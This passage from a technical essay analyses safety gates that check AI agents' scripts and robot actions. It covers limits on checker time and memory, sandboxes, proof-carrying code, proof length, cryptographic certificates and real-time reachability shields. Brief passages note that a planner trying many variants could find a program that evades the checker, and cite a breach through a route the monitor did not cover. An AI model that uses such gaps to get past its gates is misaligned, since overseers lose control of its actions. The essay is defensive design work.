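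The bound for *d*<sub>*T*</sub> will not fall in the same way, because Pérez-Acle's proof covers every possible checker, including any not yet invented. The exponential time hypothesis was a guess that nobody would find a faster algorithm.

### Memory

If a program's memory and its current place in the code take up *m* bits in total, the program has 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible states. Within 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps it must return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. A gate could therefore determine whether the program will always be safe by running it for 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps. At a billion steps a second, this takes 18 minutes for 40 bits and 585 years for 64 bits. The budget theorem implies that any always-correct checker needs about that much time for some program.

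The checker also needs memory of its own. A program can run *D* on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict. This takes the working memory of *D* plus a small amount that depends on the length of *D*. If this fitted into *m* bits, the program would be one of those that *D* has to check, and the verdict would be wrong. So *D* must use at least *m* bits, less that small amount. In practice, a gate on a small onboard computer cannot always be right about programs that may fill the memory of a large one.

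That bound applies to programs that may run forever. Under a time limit, a checker can sometimes use much less memory than the program it checks. Williams (2025) proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that memory proportional to √(*t* log *t*) is enough to reproduce any run of *t* steps on a multitape Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer. For a trillion steps, this is about six million memory cells, before constant factors, while the original run might have used a trillion. The method saves memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, which makes it slow and therefore of little use for a gate with a deadline.

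### Checking first or running under guard

A sandbox runs a program in isolation and blocks the forbidden operation if the program attempts it. Running a program there for its full allowance takes about *T* steps. An always-correct check of the program's text also takes about *T* steps for some programs, so its worst case is no better than the sandbox's, apart from a constant factor. A check that is faster for every program must sometimes abstain or be wrong. Verifiers that read code without running it are fast because they sometimes abstain, and a classifier that is trained to recognise dangerous code and always gives a verdict is fast because it is sometimes wrong.

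This gives designers a reason to do some of the enforcement while a script runs instead of beforehand. A sandbox can let harmless operations take effect as they occur, so the user doesn't have to wait for a full trial run. But it may also stop a script halfway, a problem that checking beforehand avoids. For example, if a script has withdrawn money from one account and the sandbox blocks the deposit into the other, someone has to correct the accounts.

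A sandbox, like any gate, protects only the routes that pass through it. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* analyses a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and identifies a registry as a route the monitor did not cover.

### How often an ordinary program defeats a short test

The proofs need only one awkward program for each checker. To measure how common such programs are, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated computer, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% of them were unsafe. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if nothing forbidden had happened by then.

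An 8-step test caught every unsafe program of 4 instructions, but it wrongly permitted 30.2% of the unsafe programs of 24 instructions, or about one in 200 of all programs of that length. At that program length, a 16-step test missed 2.9% of the unsafe programs and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs in the entire sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Most unsafe programs misbehaved early, with a median first violation between steps 2 and 6 at every program length.

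Violations in random programs usually appear early, but it is easy to write a program that delays one until after the test ends. Pérez-Acle describes a program that counts down from a chosen number *d* and performs the forbidden operation at step 2*d* + 3. Counting down from 63 puts the violation at step 129, one step after a 128-step test ends. The random programs could load only the numbers 0 to 7, and a single countdown from 7 is over by step 17, so the sample contained few simple ways to cause a long delay.

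These percentages are not error rates for scripts that language models write, and Pérez-Acle does not offer the simulations as an estimate of how deployed agents behave. Useful software often waits deliberately. For example, a backup script may delete old files only after thirty days. If one of those files is under legal protection, the violation comes a month after the script starts, even though no one intended harm, and a 128-step test would not detect it.

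*Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* gives a theoretical reason why nobody can find a testing time that suits all programs. For each program length, there is a cut-off time after which any program still running will never stop. Anyone who knew the cut-off could determine whether a program of that length halts by running it until then, but no program can compute the cut-off for every length.

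For some rules, even long tests still give wrong results. Pérez-Acle tested confidentiality by comparing what each program had published after a fixed number of steps under two values of a secret. Between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs failed, depending on program length, and running the test longer did not reduce this share. At 1,024 and 4,096 steps, every compliant program that failed published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one output was longer than the other when the test stopped.

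### A list of programs that the gate can admit

A gate does not have to judge every program correctly. It has to let through the programs that people need and keep out the unsafe ones, and it may refuse the rest. Write *O* for the programs that the gate must allow, *P* for all the safe programs and *A* for those that it actually admits. The requirement is

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*,

which means that *A* contains everything in *O* and nothing outside *P*. The list *A* can be a test, such as "contains no loops and no forbidden operation", and need not name programs one by one.

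Pérez-Acle proves that a gate can meet this requirement and always reach a verdict exactly when some such *A* has a membership test that always finishes. If the test only confirms members, the gate still admits everything it must, but it may run forever on other programs. With a timeout, the gate refuses those programs instead, but it may also refuse members of *O* that take too long to confirm. A gate with a deadline therefore needs a test that finishes within the time limit for every member of *O*.

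Because of the theorem, it is worth writing down what the AI system must be able to do. An assistant for an accounts department may need only to add up columns and draw charts. Its gate could admit only scripts that use a few read-only commands and loops whose length is fixed in advance. It would refuse many harmless scripts, but none that the department needs. If the department insisted on being able to run every safe program and set no limit on running time, there would be no suitable list of what to admit.

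A crude list of forbidden operations can rule out many safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a simple kind with three, four or five states. The rule "no forbidden operation anywhere" never admitted an unsafe machine, but it admitted only 47.3% of the safe machines with five states, compared with 71.9% of those with three. Better tests reject fewer safe programs. On all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions on the simulated computer, a combination of sound tests settled the safety of 98.2%. Those programs are tiny, so this result is weak evidence of how the tests would perform on a real script.

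*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) describes how such restrictions limit more capable systems. If a monitor works in a restricted language, the system cannot make decisions that the language cannot express. If the monitor requires a proof with every action, the system cannot take safe actions whose proofs exceed the permitted complexity.

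### Which gates the theorem covers

The budget theorem does not affect most gates in vehicles and robots. A warehouse route is a list of moves, so it cannot contain a copy of the gate's verifier, and neither can a steering command. Checking a route or command may still be slow for other reasons, such as the number of positions that a person or another vehicle could reach.

This limit applies to agents that submit scripts in general-purpose languages such as Python. Designers can escape it by giving such agents a restricted policy language, or by refusing whatever the gate cannot prove safe, as Linux's eBPF verifier does with small programs submitted to run inside the operating system's core. Keeping the checker's code secret makes the program *d*<sub>*T*</sub> harder to write, but it still exists, and a planner that tries many variations might find a similar one.

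Designers can also reduce *T*. The blockchain Ethereum charges for each step of computation and stops a transaction when its allowance, called gas, runs out. If a script may run for only 50 milliseconds before it needs fresh approval, a complete rehearsal takes about 50 milliseconds. The gate must then check for harm that builds up over several short stretches that each look acceptable alone.

The theorem also leaves open whether someone else could do the slow work and give the gate a certificate that is short and quick to check. The number of the step at which a violation happens is the obvious certificate, and it is short but can be slow to check. Pérez-Acle points out that if every violation within *T* steps had a short certificate that was quick to check, then every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time would have solutions that are quick to check. Whether all such problems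 do is an open question in complexity theory. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post about the problems in complexity theory that AI systems had just solved, Aaronson (2026) expected a proof before long that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved quickly. Such a proof would not settle the question about certificates, because P ≠ NP is compatible with either answer.

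A gate needs short certificates only for the programs that people want to run, and many of these programs have them. For example, a script that adds up a trillion numbers and contains no command to open the safe has a one-line proof of safety, however long it runs.

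## Having the proof found elsewhere and only checked at the gate

A gate doesn't have to search for a proof if whoever proposes the action supplies one. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, called this proof-carrying code. They wanted the kernel, the privileged core of an operating system, to run small programs from untrusted users at full speed without endangering the rest of the machine. The user's computer does the slow search for a proof, and the kernel only has to check it with a small proof checker.

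### How proof-carrying code works

The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, which consists of rules for turning any program into a logical formula, axioms that a proof may use, and a list of what a program may assume when it starts. The formula, called the safety predicate, states every condition that must hold for the program to run safely. The user has to prove it from the axioms and assumptions.

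In one example, the kernel keeps a table in which each user has a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both, but it may change the data only if the tag isn't zero. A seven-instruction program reads the tag and, if it isn't zero, adds one to the data. Its safety predicate requires that both words be readable, and that the data be writable whenever the tag isn't zero. The published assumptions guarantee this, so the proof is short, and the kernel can check it in 1.4 milliseconds.

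The kernel computes the predicate from the program it receives, so a user cannot attach a valid proof about some other program. If someone alters the program in transit, the predicate normally changes and the proof no longer matches it. If the proof still matches, the altered program is also safe. The kernel therefore doesn't need to know or trust the author, which makes the method attractive when the author is a language model.

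Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, which are small programs that look at each incoming network packet and decide whether an application wants it. They measured the cost of checking on a workstation with a 175 MHz processor:

| Packets that the filter accepts | Instructions | Program and proof | Checking time | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms | 5.5 KB |
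| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms | 8.7 KB |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms | 15.1 KB |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms | 24.6 KB |

Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times as long as checking it. The checker was about five pages of C code.

The kernel checks a filter once and then runs it on every packet without further tests. A standard alternative was an interpreter that tests each memory access as it happens. Compared with the interpreter, the TCP filter saved enough time to offset its proof check after 1,200 packets, or just over a second on the network that Necula and Lee recorded. A language-model agent that writes a new script for every task doesn't get this saving, because each script runs once and the gate has to check a new proof for it.

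### Short programs with long proofs

In these tests, checking time grew roughly in proportion to the combined length of the program and proof, at about 2 microseconds per byte, so checking is fast only if proofs stay short. Necula and Lee warn that a proof can be exponentially longer than its program, most likely when the program contains many if-statements in a row. Twenty in a row give more than a million possible paths. The safety predicate can grow in the same way. The kernel writes out the predicate before it checks the proof, so a malicious program could exhaust the kernel's memory even without a proof, and the gate needs to limit this step too.

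Users can keep the proof short by stating what is true at chosen points in the program, so that the proof deals with each stretch between those points separately. Dividing twenty if-statements into two stretches of ten reduces a million paths to about two thousand. Every loop needs a statement of this kind, called a loop invariant. Necula and Lee wrote the loop invariants by hand because their theorem prover could not find them. Their example with a loop, a 39-instruction checksum routine, took 3.6 milliseconds to check.

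The proof language also affects the checking time. In the full logical framework that the 1996 system used, checking takes exponential time in the worst case. A 1997 version used a restricted form of the language that avoids the problem.

### The pigeonhole principle

Some simple facts have no short proof under a given set of rules. The best-known example is the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. This is obvious to people but very hard to prove for many SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. The formula here has one variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and the solver has to prove that no assignment gives every pigeon its own hole.

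Many solvers' proofs rest on a single rule called resolution. From "A or B" and "not A or C", it derives "B or C". Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the length of the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of holes. If a gate accepts only resolution proofs, even a perfect prover cannot send it a short proof of the pigeonhole principle.

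Extended resolution also lets a proof introduce new variables as abbreviations. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that this is enough to prove the pigeonhole principle in polynomial length. Suppose 101 pigeons each had their own hole among 100. Remove the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, move it to the hole the removed pigeon left. Now 100 pigeons each have their own hole among 99. Repeating this eventually leaves two pigeons that each have their own hole when only one hole is left, which is impossible. The new variables describe where the pigeons are after each reduction. *Extended ASP tableaux and rule redundancy in normal logic programs* (2008) explains that each reduction by one hole takes only a polynomial number of resolution steps.

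Even a polynomial proof can be long. *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (2022) reports that Cook's proof for 100 holes adds 26,169,100 clauses (statements of the form "A or B"), and gives a shorter proof with 2,456,527. Two leading SAT solvers, CaDiCaL and Kissat, produced proofs that grew exponentially and, beyond ten holes, were far longer than either of these. The solvers did not find the abbreviations that make a short proof possible.

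### What a stronger checker costs

Extended resolution needs only a slightly larger checker, which must confirm that each abbreviation uses a new name. Richer proof systems need more code, and a mistake in that code can cause the checker to accept a false proof. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system for proof-carrying code in which users must trust only the safety specification and one small C program. Its designers avoided software libraries and kept the program small enough for people to inspect in machine language. They had reason to be careful, since an earlier investigation of web browsers that ran Java had found about one security bug per 3,000 lines of code.

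Trusting more code can make checking much faster. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) proves that every algorithm of the usual kind needs at least 23 multiplications to multiply two 3×3 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2. The proof has to rule out 75,327,600 cases. Tomar wrote it in Lean, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every step. In one version, the core program evaluates every check itself. In another version, Lean compiles the largest checks into machine code, which runs 100 to 1,000 times faster than the core program, but anyone who relies on this version must also trust Lean's compiler and the software that runs the compiled code.

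A mathematician can wait for the slower version, but the designer of a gate with a deadline may have to choose the faster one. The compiler then becomes one of the parts whose failure could make the gate unsound.

### Shorter proofs about neural networks

Neural network verifiers are complicated programs that use rounded arithmetic, so a bug or a rounding error can produce a false "safe" verdict. A separate proof checker can catch such mistakes, but the proofs are often huge. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to shrink the proofs that the Marabou verifier produces.

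Marabou divides a problem into cases until each one contradicts itself. Suppose that, in one case, a violation would require *x* = *y*, *x* ≥ 2 and *y* ≤ 1. The last two conditions give *x* − *y* ≥ 1, but the first gives *x* − *y* = 0, so the case is impossible. In larger cases, the proof lists a multiplier for each equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results and confirms the contradiction, without searching. However, there can be exponentially many cases, and Marabou also saves many intermediate results, each with its own list of multipliers, in case a later step needs them.

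Whenever a case ends in a contradiction, the new algorithms trace which saved results the contradiction depends on and look for any the proof can do without. For example, the saved results might imply that a sum that should equal zero is at most −2. If dropping one of them raises that limit only to −1, the contradiction remains and the dropped result is unnecessary. The best-performing algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to verification time, except on some benchmarks where verification became slightly faster.

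Minimization also saved memory while Marabou was searching. Isac and colleagues ran 180 queries about networks for drone collision avoidance, each limited to 16 GB of memory and five hours. The original version of Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of them. When the program tracked which results it had used and deleted the others during the search, no query ran out of memory, though 29 ran out of time. The number of properties proved rose from 82 to 107.

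The averages for three of the benchmarks, after minimization, show how much checking speed varies:

| What the networks do | Lists of multipliers | Verification time | Checking time | Lists checked per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 8,027 | 0.59 s | 0.11 s | 73,000 |
| Drone collision avoidance | 53,145 | 288 s | 8.15 s | 6,500 |
| Image classification | 11,550 | 1,406 s | 365 s | 32 |

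Before minimization, the image-classification proofs took an average of 1,633 seconds to check and only 1,278 seconds to find.

### From a deadline to a maximum proof length

If a checker processes *r* items per second, and the gate has *T* seconds of which it needs *T*<sub>0</sub> for other work, the longest proof it can accept has

*L* = *r* × (*T* − *T*<sub>0</sub>)

items. Take the 0.2-second check from the braking example, and suppose the gate needs 0.05 seconds to receive the proof and work out what it must establish. Assume that the checker processes 6,500 lists of multipliers per second, the average for the drone networks. The longest acceptable proof then has 6,500 × 0.15 = 975 lists. The average drone proof is more than fifty times as long, even after minimization. At the rate for image classification, the limit would be about five lists.

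A time budget must be based on the checker's worst-case rate. Isac and colleagues suspect that checking time depends on how many numbers in a list are non-zero. If so, their number would predict the time better than the number of lists. The gate can count the non-zero numbers as the proof arrives and refuse a proof that has too many before checking begins. It still needs a timer in case the estimate is wrong.

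Eight seconds is far too long for a drone in flight but acceptable before take-off. If a network doesn't change in flight, a proof that covers all its permitted inputs needs checking only once, and its developers can rely on it for every later decision.

A proof about a smaller network might be shorter still. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "abstract proof", which combines a proof that a simplified network has the required property with a proof that the simplified network over-approximates the original, meaning that its possible outputs include every output of the original. The method simplifies a network by merging neurons with similar output ranges, then replacing fixed numbers in the next layer with intervals wide enough to cover the resulting error. If the intervals are too wide, the simplified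 network may appear to violate the property even though the original satisfies it, and the method has to restore some detail and try again.

The method produces no proof until a verification succeeds, so any fast verifier can handle the early attempts. Elboher and colleagues expect much shorter proofs but left implementation and evaluation to later work. The checker would still have to compare the simplified network with the original, so very large networks would remain slow to check.

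### Certificates that stay short

Some cryptographic certificates stay short even when the computation they certify is long. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that AI agents attach them to consequential actions such as payments.

The first step is to turn the policy into a polynomial that equals zero if the action complies and is positive otherwise. "Equals" becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose a payment must go to supplier number *s*, and that either manager 1 or manager 2 must approve it. If the payee is *p* and the approver is *a*, the polynomial is

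(*p* − *s*)² + (*a* − 1)² × (*a* − 2)².

It is zero when the payee is right and either manager has approved. If employee 3 approves the payment instead, the second term is 4 × 1 = 4, and the payment fails.

For a longer computation, the prover fills in a table with one column for each step. To prove that 2² = 4, the prover might list 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4. Each column after the first also points to the earlier step it relies on, and a polynomial condition tests that the column follows from that step.

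The gate checks the table without reading all of it. The prover first commits cryptographically to the polynomials that encode the table, so that it cannot change them later. The gate then tests the required equation at one or a few random points. This works because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is a trillion and there are 2<sup>256</sup> points to choose from, a false equation passes at a random point with probability about 10<sup>−65</sup>. In many such systems, the gate's work grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length.

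This saving requires extra work from the prover, which has to carry out the entire computation, record every step and do cryptographic work on the record. That takes much longer than the computation alone. Gabbay gives no timings and leaves measuring the prover's overhead to future work. That overhead determines whether the method suits a gate with a deadline. If the agent has only just chosen the action, the prover's time counts against the deadline, however quickly the gate can check the result.

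Such certificates could replace some slow checks at the gate when there is time to prepare them. A prover could run a program to the step where it breaks a rule and send a short cryptographic certificate of the result, rather than sending only the step number and leaving the gate to run the program that far. It could also run an ordinary proof checker on a very long proof and certify that the checker accepted it.

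Neither use answers the open question of whether every violation has a short certificate that is quick to check. That question is about certificates that cannot exist for false claims, whereas cryptographic certificates for false claims can exist but should be infeasible to find.

The guarantee therefore depends on cryptographic assumptions, the compiler that turns the policy into polynomials, and properly chosen settings for the proof system. Gabbay stresses that a certificate cannot establish that the policy is good. It also cannot establish that the inputs are true, so an agent that enters the wrong invoice number may still get a valid certificate for the payment.

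### Proving the gate once

A one-time proof about the gate, like the one by Moon and Varshney, removes the need for a separate proof of each action. They verified PocketFlow, a small framework for building language-model agents, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The agent can request only four types of action. It may read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools and take a limited number of steps.

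Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to verify each route through the program. The language models that wrote the specifications and proofs used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. At run time, the gate only has to compare a file path, a tool name or a step count with the policy.

The proof is less useful if the permitted actions are very general. Moon and Varshney point out that if the agent may run any command, the guarantee is only as strong as whatever controls those commands. For example, the proof might show that the agent can act only by submitting scripts, but not that the scripts are harmless.

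A one-time proof can also cover the software that runs the scripts. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that translates scripts into machine code while they run. Attackers often target such engines because one wrong assumption in the translation can let a script corrupt memory. A Lean proof establishes that no script can make the engine crash, where crashing includes accessing forbidden memory and executing data that is not permitted code. The proof covers the finished executable, so users need not trust the C compiler that built it. While writing the proof, AI agents found bugs such as a missing check on whether the processor had cleared old instructions.

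With such an engine, no script needs its own proof that it won't crash the engine. The theorem doesn't rule out a well-formed command that writes the wrong data, so a gate would still have to control which files and services the script can use.

When one proof covers every decision, a mistake in the specification affects every decision. Moon and Varshney found such a mistake in an experiment with an agent that retrieves documents. The specification template had no field for some of what this agent did. A language model that could see the agent's code left a related field empty, so a rule about that field was true but had no effect, just as "every file on the list of reads is inside the workspace" is true if the list is always empty. Dafny accepted the proof, and three automatic tests of the specification missed the problem.

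One safeguard is to prove that a guarantee applies to at least one real case. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) does this for GPU programs by pairing each correctness theorem with a second theorem, which shows that a concrete run meets the first theorem's conditions. This wouldn't catch every empty rule, but it prevents a theorem from being true only because its conditions can't be met.

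### When AI writes the proofs

In 1996, Necula and Lee considered automatic proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to wide use of their method. AI has since made this obstacle much smaller. The first verified version of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, took about three person-years. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents took six weeks to move a later version, whose original modules contained 149,038 lines, from one proof assistant to another. For the JavaScript engine, agents guided by one researcher wrote 485,000 lines of Lean in four weeks, or about 75 lines of proof for each line of C. Ebner notes that this ratio would be too much work for people but is manageable for agents.

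An AI planner could therefore write a script and its proof together, as Necula and Lee's users did, and neither would have to be trusted. But checking a large proof in a general proof assistant takes too long for many gates. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) describes 59,340 lines of AI-written Lean in 57 files. Recompiling one of the heavier files took 6 to 14 seconds. Loading Lean's mathematics library took about 29 seconds from disk, and 0.7 to 0.9 seconds when it was already in memory. Even the faster load takes several times as long as the 0.2-second check. For the JavaScript engine, Lean needed 5 to 25 seconds for each loop in the control flow and about 80 seconds to check the executable file.

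Before deployment, such times hardly matter. If all 57 files took 14 seconds each, one computer could recompile them in about 13 minutes. People and AI agents write proofs in short commands, and compiling includes expanding these into full logical steps. A gate that received the expanded proof could skip that work. For deadlines of a few milliseconds, a small checker built for one policy, like the one for packet filters, is still the safer choice.

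Gates could also copy the way Lean sets budgets. By default, Lean allows each definition or theorem 200,000 "heartbeats", a unit based on how much memory the program requests rather than on time. Every part of the numerical-analysis proofs stayed within this limit. The count is the same on fast and slow computers, so people writing a proof can find out in advance whether it will pass. The gate also needs a timer, because the same number of heartbeats can take different amounts of time.

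As proofs become easier to produce, a mistake becomes more likely to be in the statement being proved than in the proof. *CompCert4Lean* warns that Lean can accept a proof of a wrongly translated statement. Language-model agents wrote all the Lean code for *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), but people still had to confirm that the final theorem and every definition it used matched the mathematics they had intended. People could not do that for each action of a busy agent. Proof-carrying code removes the need, because the gate derives the statement from the program using published rules, and people need to audit those rules only when the rules change.

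## Proving safety for only the next few seconds

A gate can also save work by checking a shorter period. If it makes a new decision every half second, it can prove safety for just the next few seconds, rather than the whole journey, and then check again. Each check takes less computation over a shorter horizon because other people and vehicles have less time to do something unexpected.

### What a short horizon leaves out

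The vehicle in the braking example needs 3 seconds and 22.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s. Suppose a wall blocks the road 20 metres ahead. In the next second the vehicle covers 15 metres and hits nothing, so a gate with a one-second horizon can correctly prove that driving on is safe for that second. The crash is already unavoidable, but it happens after the one-second horizon ends.

Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues explain in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) that ruling out such states completely would require an infinite horizon, which is infeasible. A longer horizon makes them rarer but requires more computing and causes more false alarms. As the horizon grows, so does the range of positions another car might occupy, until those positions fill the road and the gate rejects everything. Bogomolov, Manzanas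 Lopez and colleagues warn in *Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* (2023) that long horizons make vehicles overly cautious for this reason.

### Ending every approved plan somewhere safe

A gate can avoid these traps by following the Simplex rule that the fallback must be able to recover after every approved action. The gate can establish this over a short horizon by showing that the fallback would safely reach a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill for a car or a hover for a quadrotor. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a version called model predictive shielding. Before each action of a learned policy, the gate checks whether a safe policy could reach such a state within *k* steps after that action. If not, the safe policy takes over immediately.

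A system that starts with a known escape always has one, because the gate approves an action only after finding an escape that begins where the action ends. At the next decision, the gate looks for a new escape. If it finds none or runs out of time, the system uses the escape it already has.

Suppose the vehicle is 40 metres from the wall, the gate decides every half second whether it may continue at 15 m/s, and computing takes no time. Driving on for half a second would leave 32.5 metres, which is more than the 22.5 needed for braking, so the gate approves. Another half second would leave 25 metres, so the gate approves again. A third would leave only 17.5 metres, so the gate refuses, and the vehicle brakes and stops 2.5 metres from the wall.

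Each of these checks covers 3.5 seconds, with half a second of driving and 3 seconds of braking. The horizon depends on how long the fallback takes, not on the length of the journey. An hour's drive needs 7,200 short checks instead of one proof that covers the whole hour.

The argument works only if the end state is safe. A car that stops in the fast lane, for example, may be hit from behind. The gate also needs correct limits on what others might do while the fallback runs. These checks cover only the states the system meets, whereas a full proof made in advance would cover every permitted starting state. Nobody knows beforehand how often the fallback will interrupt the journey.

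### Growing a box around the current state

Real-time reachability is a way to predict everything that could happen within the horizon, using a fixed amount of computing time. Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, developed it for gates with the Simplex architecture. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the algorithm in full:

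1. Draw a box around the current state. It has one dimension for each quantity that matters, such as position, speed and heading, and it is wide enough to allow for sensor errors.
2. Divide the horizon into small time steps. For each step, work out how fast each face of the box could move outward, and move it that far. The new box contains every state the system could reach.
3. Compare the boxes with the unsafe states. If none overlap, the verdict is "safe". Otherwise it is "uncertain".
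4. If time remains, halve the time step and start again from the original box.

A balancing pole shows why smaller steps help. The pole starts at a tilt of 1°, and the tilt grows at a rate equal to its current value, so at 2° it grows by 2° per second. The gate has to prove that the tilt stays below 3° for one second. The true tilt reaches 2.72°, so the pole is safe, but the gate has to prove this without an exact solution.

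With half-second steps, the gate can prove that the tilt stays within 2° during the first step. At no more than 2° per second, the pole gains at most 1° in half a second, which takes it from 1° to 2°. The same reasoning doubles the limit again in the second step. Smaller steps give tighter limits:

| Time step | Number of steps | Proven limit on the tilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 s | 2 | 4.00° | uncertain |
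| 1/4 s | 4 | 3.16° | uncertain |
| 1/8 s | 8 | 2.91° | safe |

If the gate has to stop after the second pass, it refuses a safe action. It never approves a dangerous one, because the boxes from every completed pass contain every real possibility. Extra time can only remove false alarms. If the permitted tilt were 2.7°, the gate would never approve the action, however long it ran. The gate must ignore any unfinished pass, which covers only part of the horizon.

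Starting again wastes little time because each pass takes about twice as long as the one before, so all the earlier passes together take less time than the last. The doubling also lets the gate estimate whether another pass will fit its budget.

Bak and colleagues combined this prediction with a precomputed region from which the safety controller can always recover. The gate can also accept a state outside that region if it proves at run time that the safety controller will bring the system into the region. A longer journal article, also called *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2016), reports that this more than doubled the region in which the gate could verify recovery for an inverted pendulum. The program ran on ARM processors and small Atmel microcontrollers, and it was the first to do such a computation in real time on embedded hardware.

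Tran and colleagues had each quadcopter in a group compute its own boxes and broadcast them so that the others could check for collisions. Part of each prediction is already out of date when it arrives, so the receiver has to subtract the time for computing and sending from the horizon, along with any disagreement between the two clocks. If the horizon is 2 seconds, computing and sending take 0.3 seconds, and each clock may be wrong by 0.01 seconds, the receiver has 1.68 seconds of usable prediction.

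### The racing-car experiments

Musau and colleagues tested a gate of this kind on one-tenth-scale model racing cars, in simulation and on hardware. The gate decided every 50 milliseconds and was allowed up to 25 milliseconds of that time to predict the next second. They based the one-second horizon on how long the car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s. They also assumed that the car would hold the proposed steering and throttle for the whole second, and that other cars would keep their speed and direction.

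Three planners drove the car. One followed a fixed route, one steered toward the widest gap, and one was a neural network that steered from camera images. Each planner drove five one-minute simulations in each of twelve settings, which differed in speed, number of cars and obstacles.

| Planner | Settings with a collision, no gate | Settings with a collision, with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Route follower | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
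| Gap follower | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Camera network | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

In two settings, the gap follower had no collisions on its own but had one in every run with the gate. The fallback may have been at fault. It was a slower, unverified version of the gap follower, and the gate didn't check whether it could recover. The gate therefore lacked the safe end state needed to extend a safety guarantee from one decision to the next. A much longer horizon eliminated the remaining collisions, but the fallback then drove far more of the time.

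The timings below are for cars at 1 m/s, with thirty one-minute runs per row. The longest time is the average of each run's slowest check.

| Computer | Budget | Average time | Longest time | Average passes | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, simulated car | 10 ms | 6.85 ms | 11.10 ms | 4.08 | 0.27% |
| Laptop, simulated car | 25 ms | 14.86 ms | 28.36 ms | 5.06 | 2.83% |
| Onboard computer, real car | 10 ms | 5.56 ms | 14.36 ms | 5.12 | 1.61% |
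| Onboard computer, real car | 25 ms | 9.36 ms | 31.60 ms | 8.69 | 0.03% |

On the laptop, a budget two and a half times as large allowed only one more pass. The onboard computer ran more passes because the real track was narrow. The program's boxes often touched a wall, and it abandons a pass as soon as that happens.

A missed-deadline rate of 2.83% means about one late verdict every two seconds. Most of these verdicts probably still arrived within the 50-millisecond control period, but the gate had no guaranteed maximum because it ran on ordinary Linux and its estimate of the next pass's running time was sometimes too low. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* (Lübke and Schupp, 2021) addresses this problem with an algorithm that chooses its precision in advance to suit the time left, so that engineers can calculate its worst-case execution time. The lowest bound on a small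 Infineon microcontroller was 32.861 milliseconds, which exceeds the racing car's 25-millisecond budget but is known in advance, so a designer can allow for it.

Many refusals came from uncertainty that more computing could not remove. When the gate had exact values for the car's position and physical constants, the camera network stayed in control 80% of the time. With 30% uncertainty in the constants, that share fell to 45%. With 45% uncertainty in the constants and a position estimated from sensors, it fell below 2%, because the boxes had become hundreds of times larger.

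Bogomolov and colleagues later used the same kind of prediction inside the planner. Their program computes where the other cars might go, marks out a safe area, and plans only within it. This could reduce refusals, because the planner no longer proposes routes through areas that the prediction rules out. They tested the program in simulation, assuming perfect knowledge of every car's position.

### Blocking the riskiest actions

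A box gives an unlikely event the same weight as a likely one. When other agents behave randomly, nearly every action carries some risk, so a gate that allowed only actions certain to be safe might block them all. A shield is a gate that blocks a learned policy's actions only when their computed risk is too high.

Könighofer and colleagues compute that risk with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every outcome. For each action, the shield computes the probability of breaking the rule within the next *h* steps, assuming that the agent chooses the safest actions afterwards. It allows an action if

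*δ* × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

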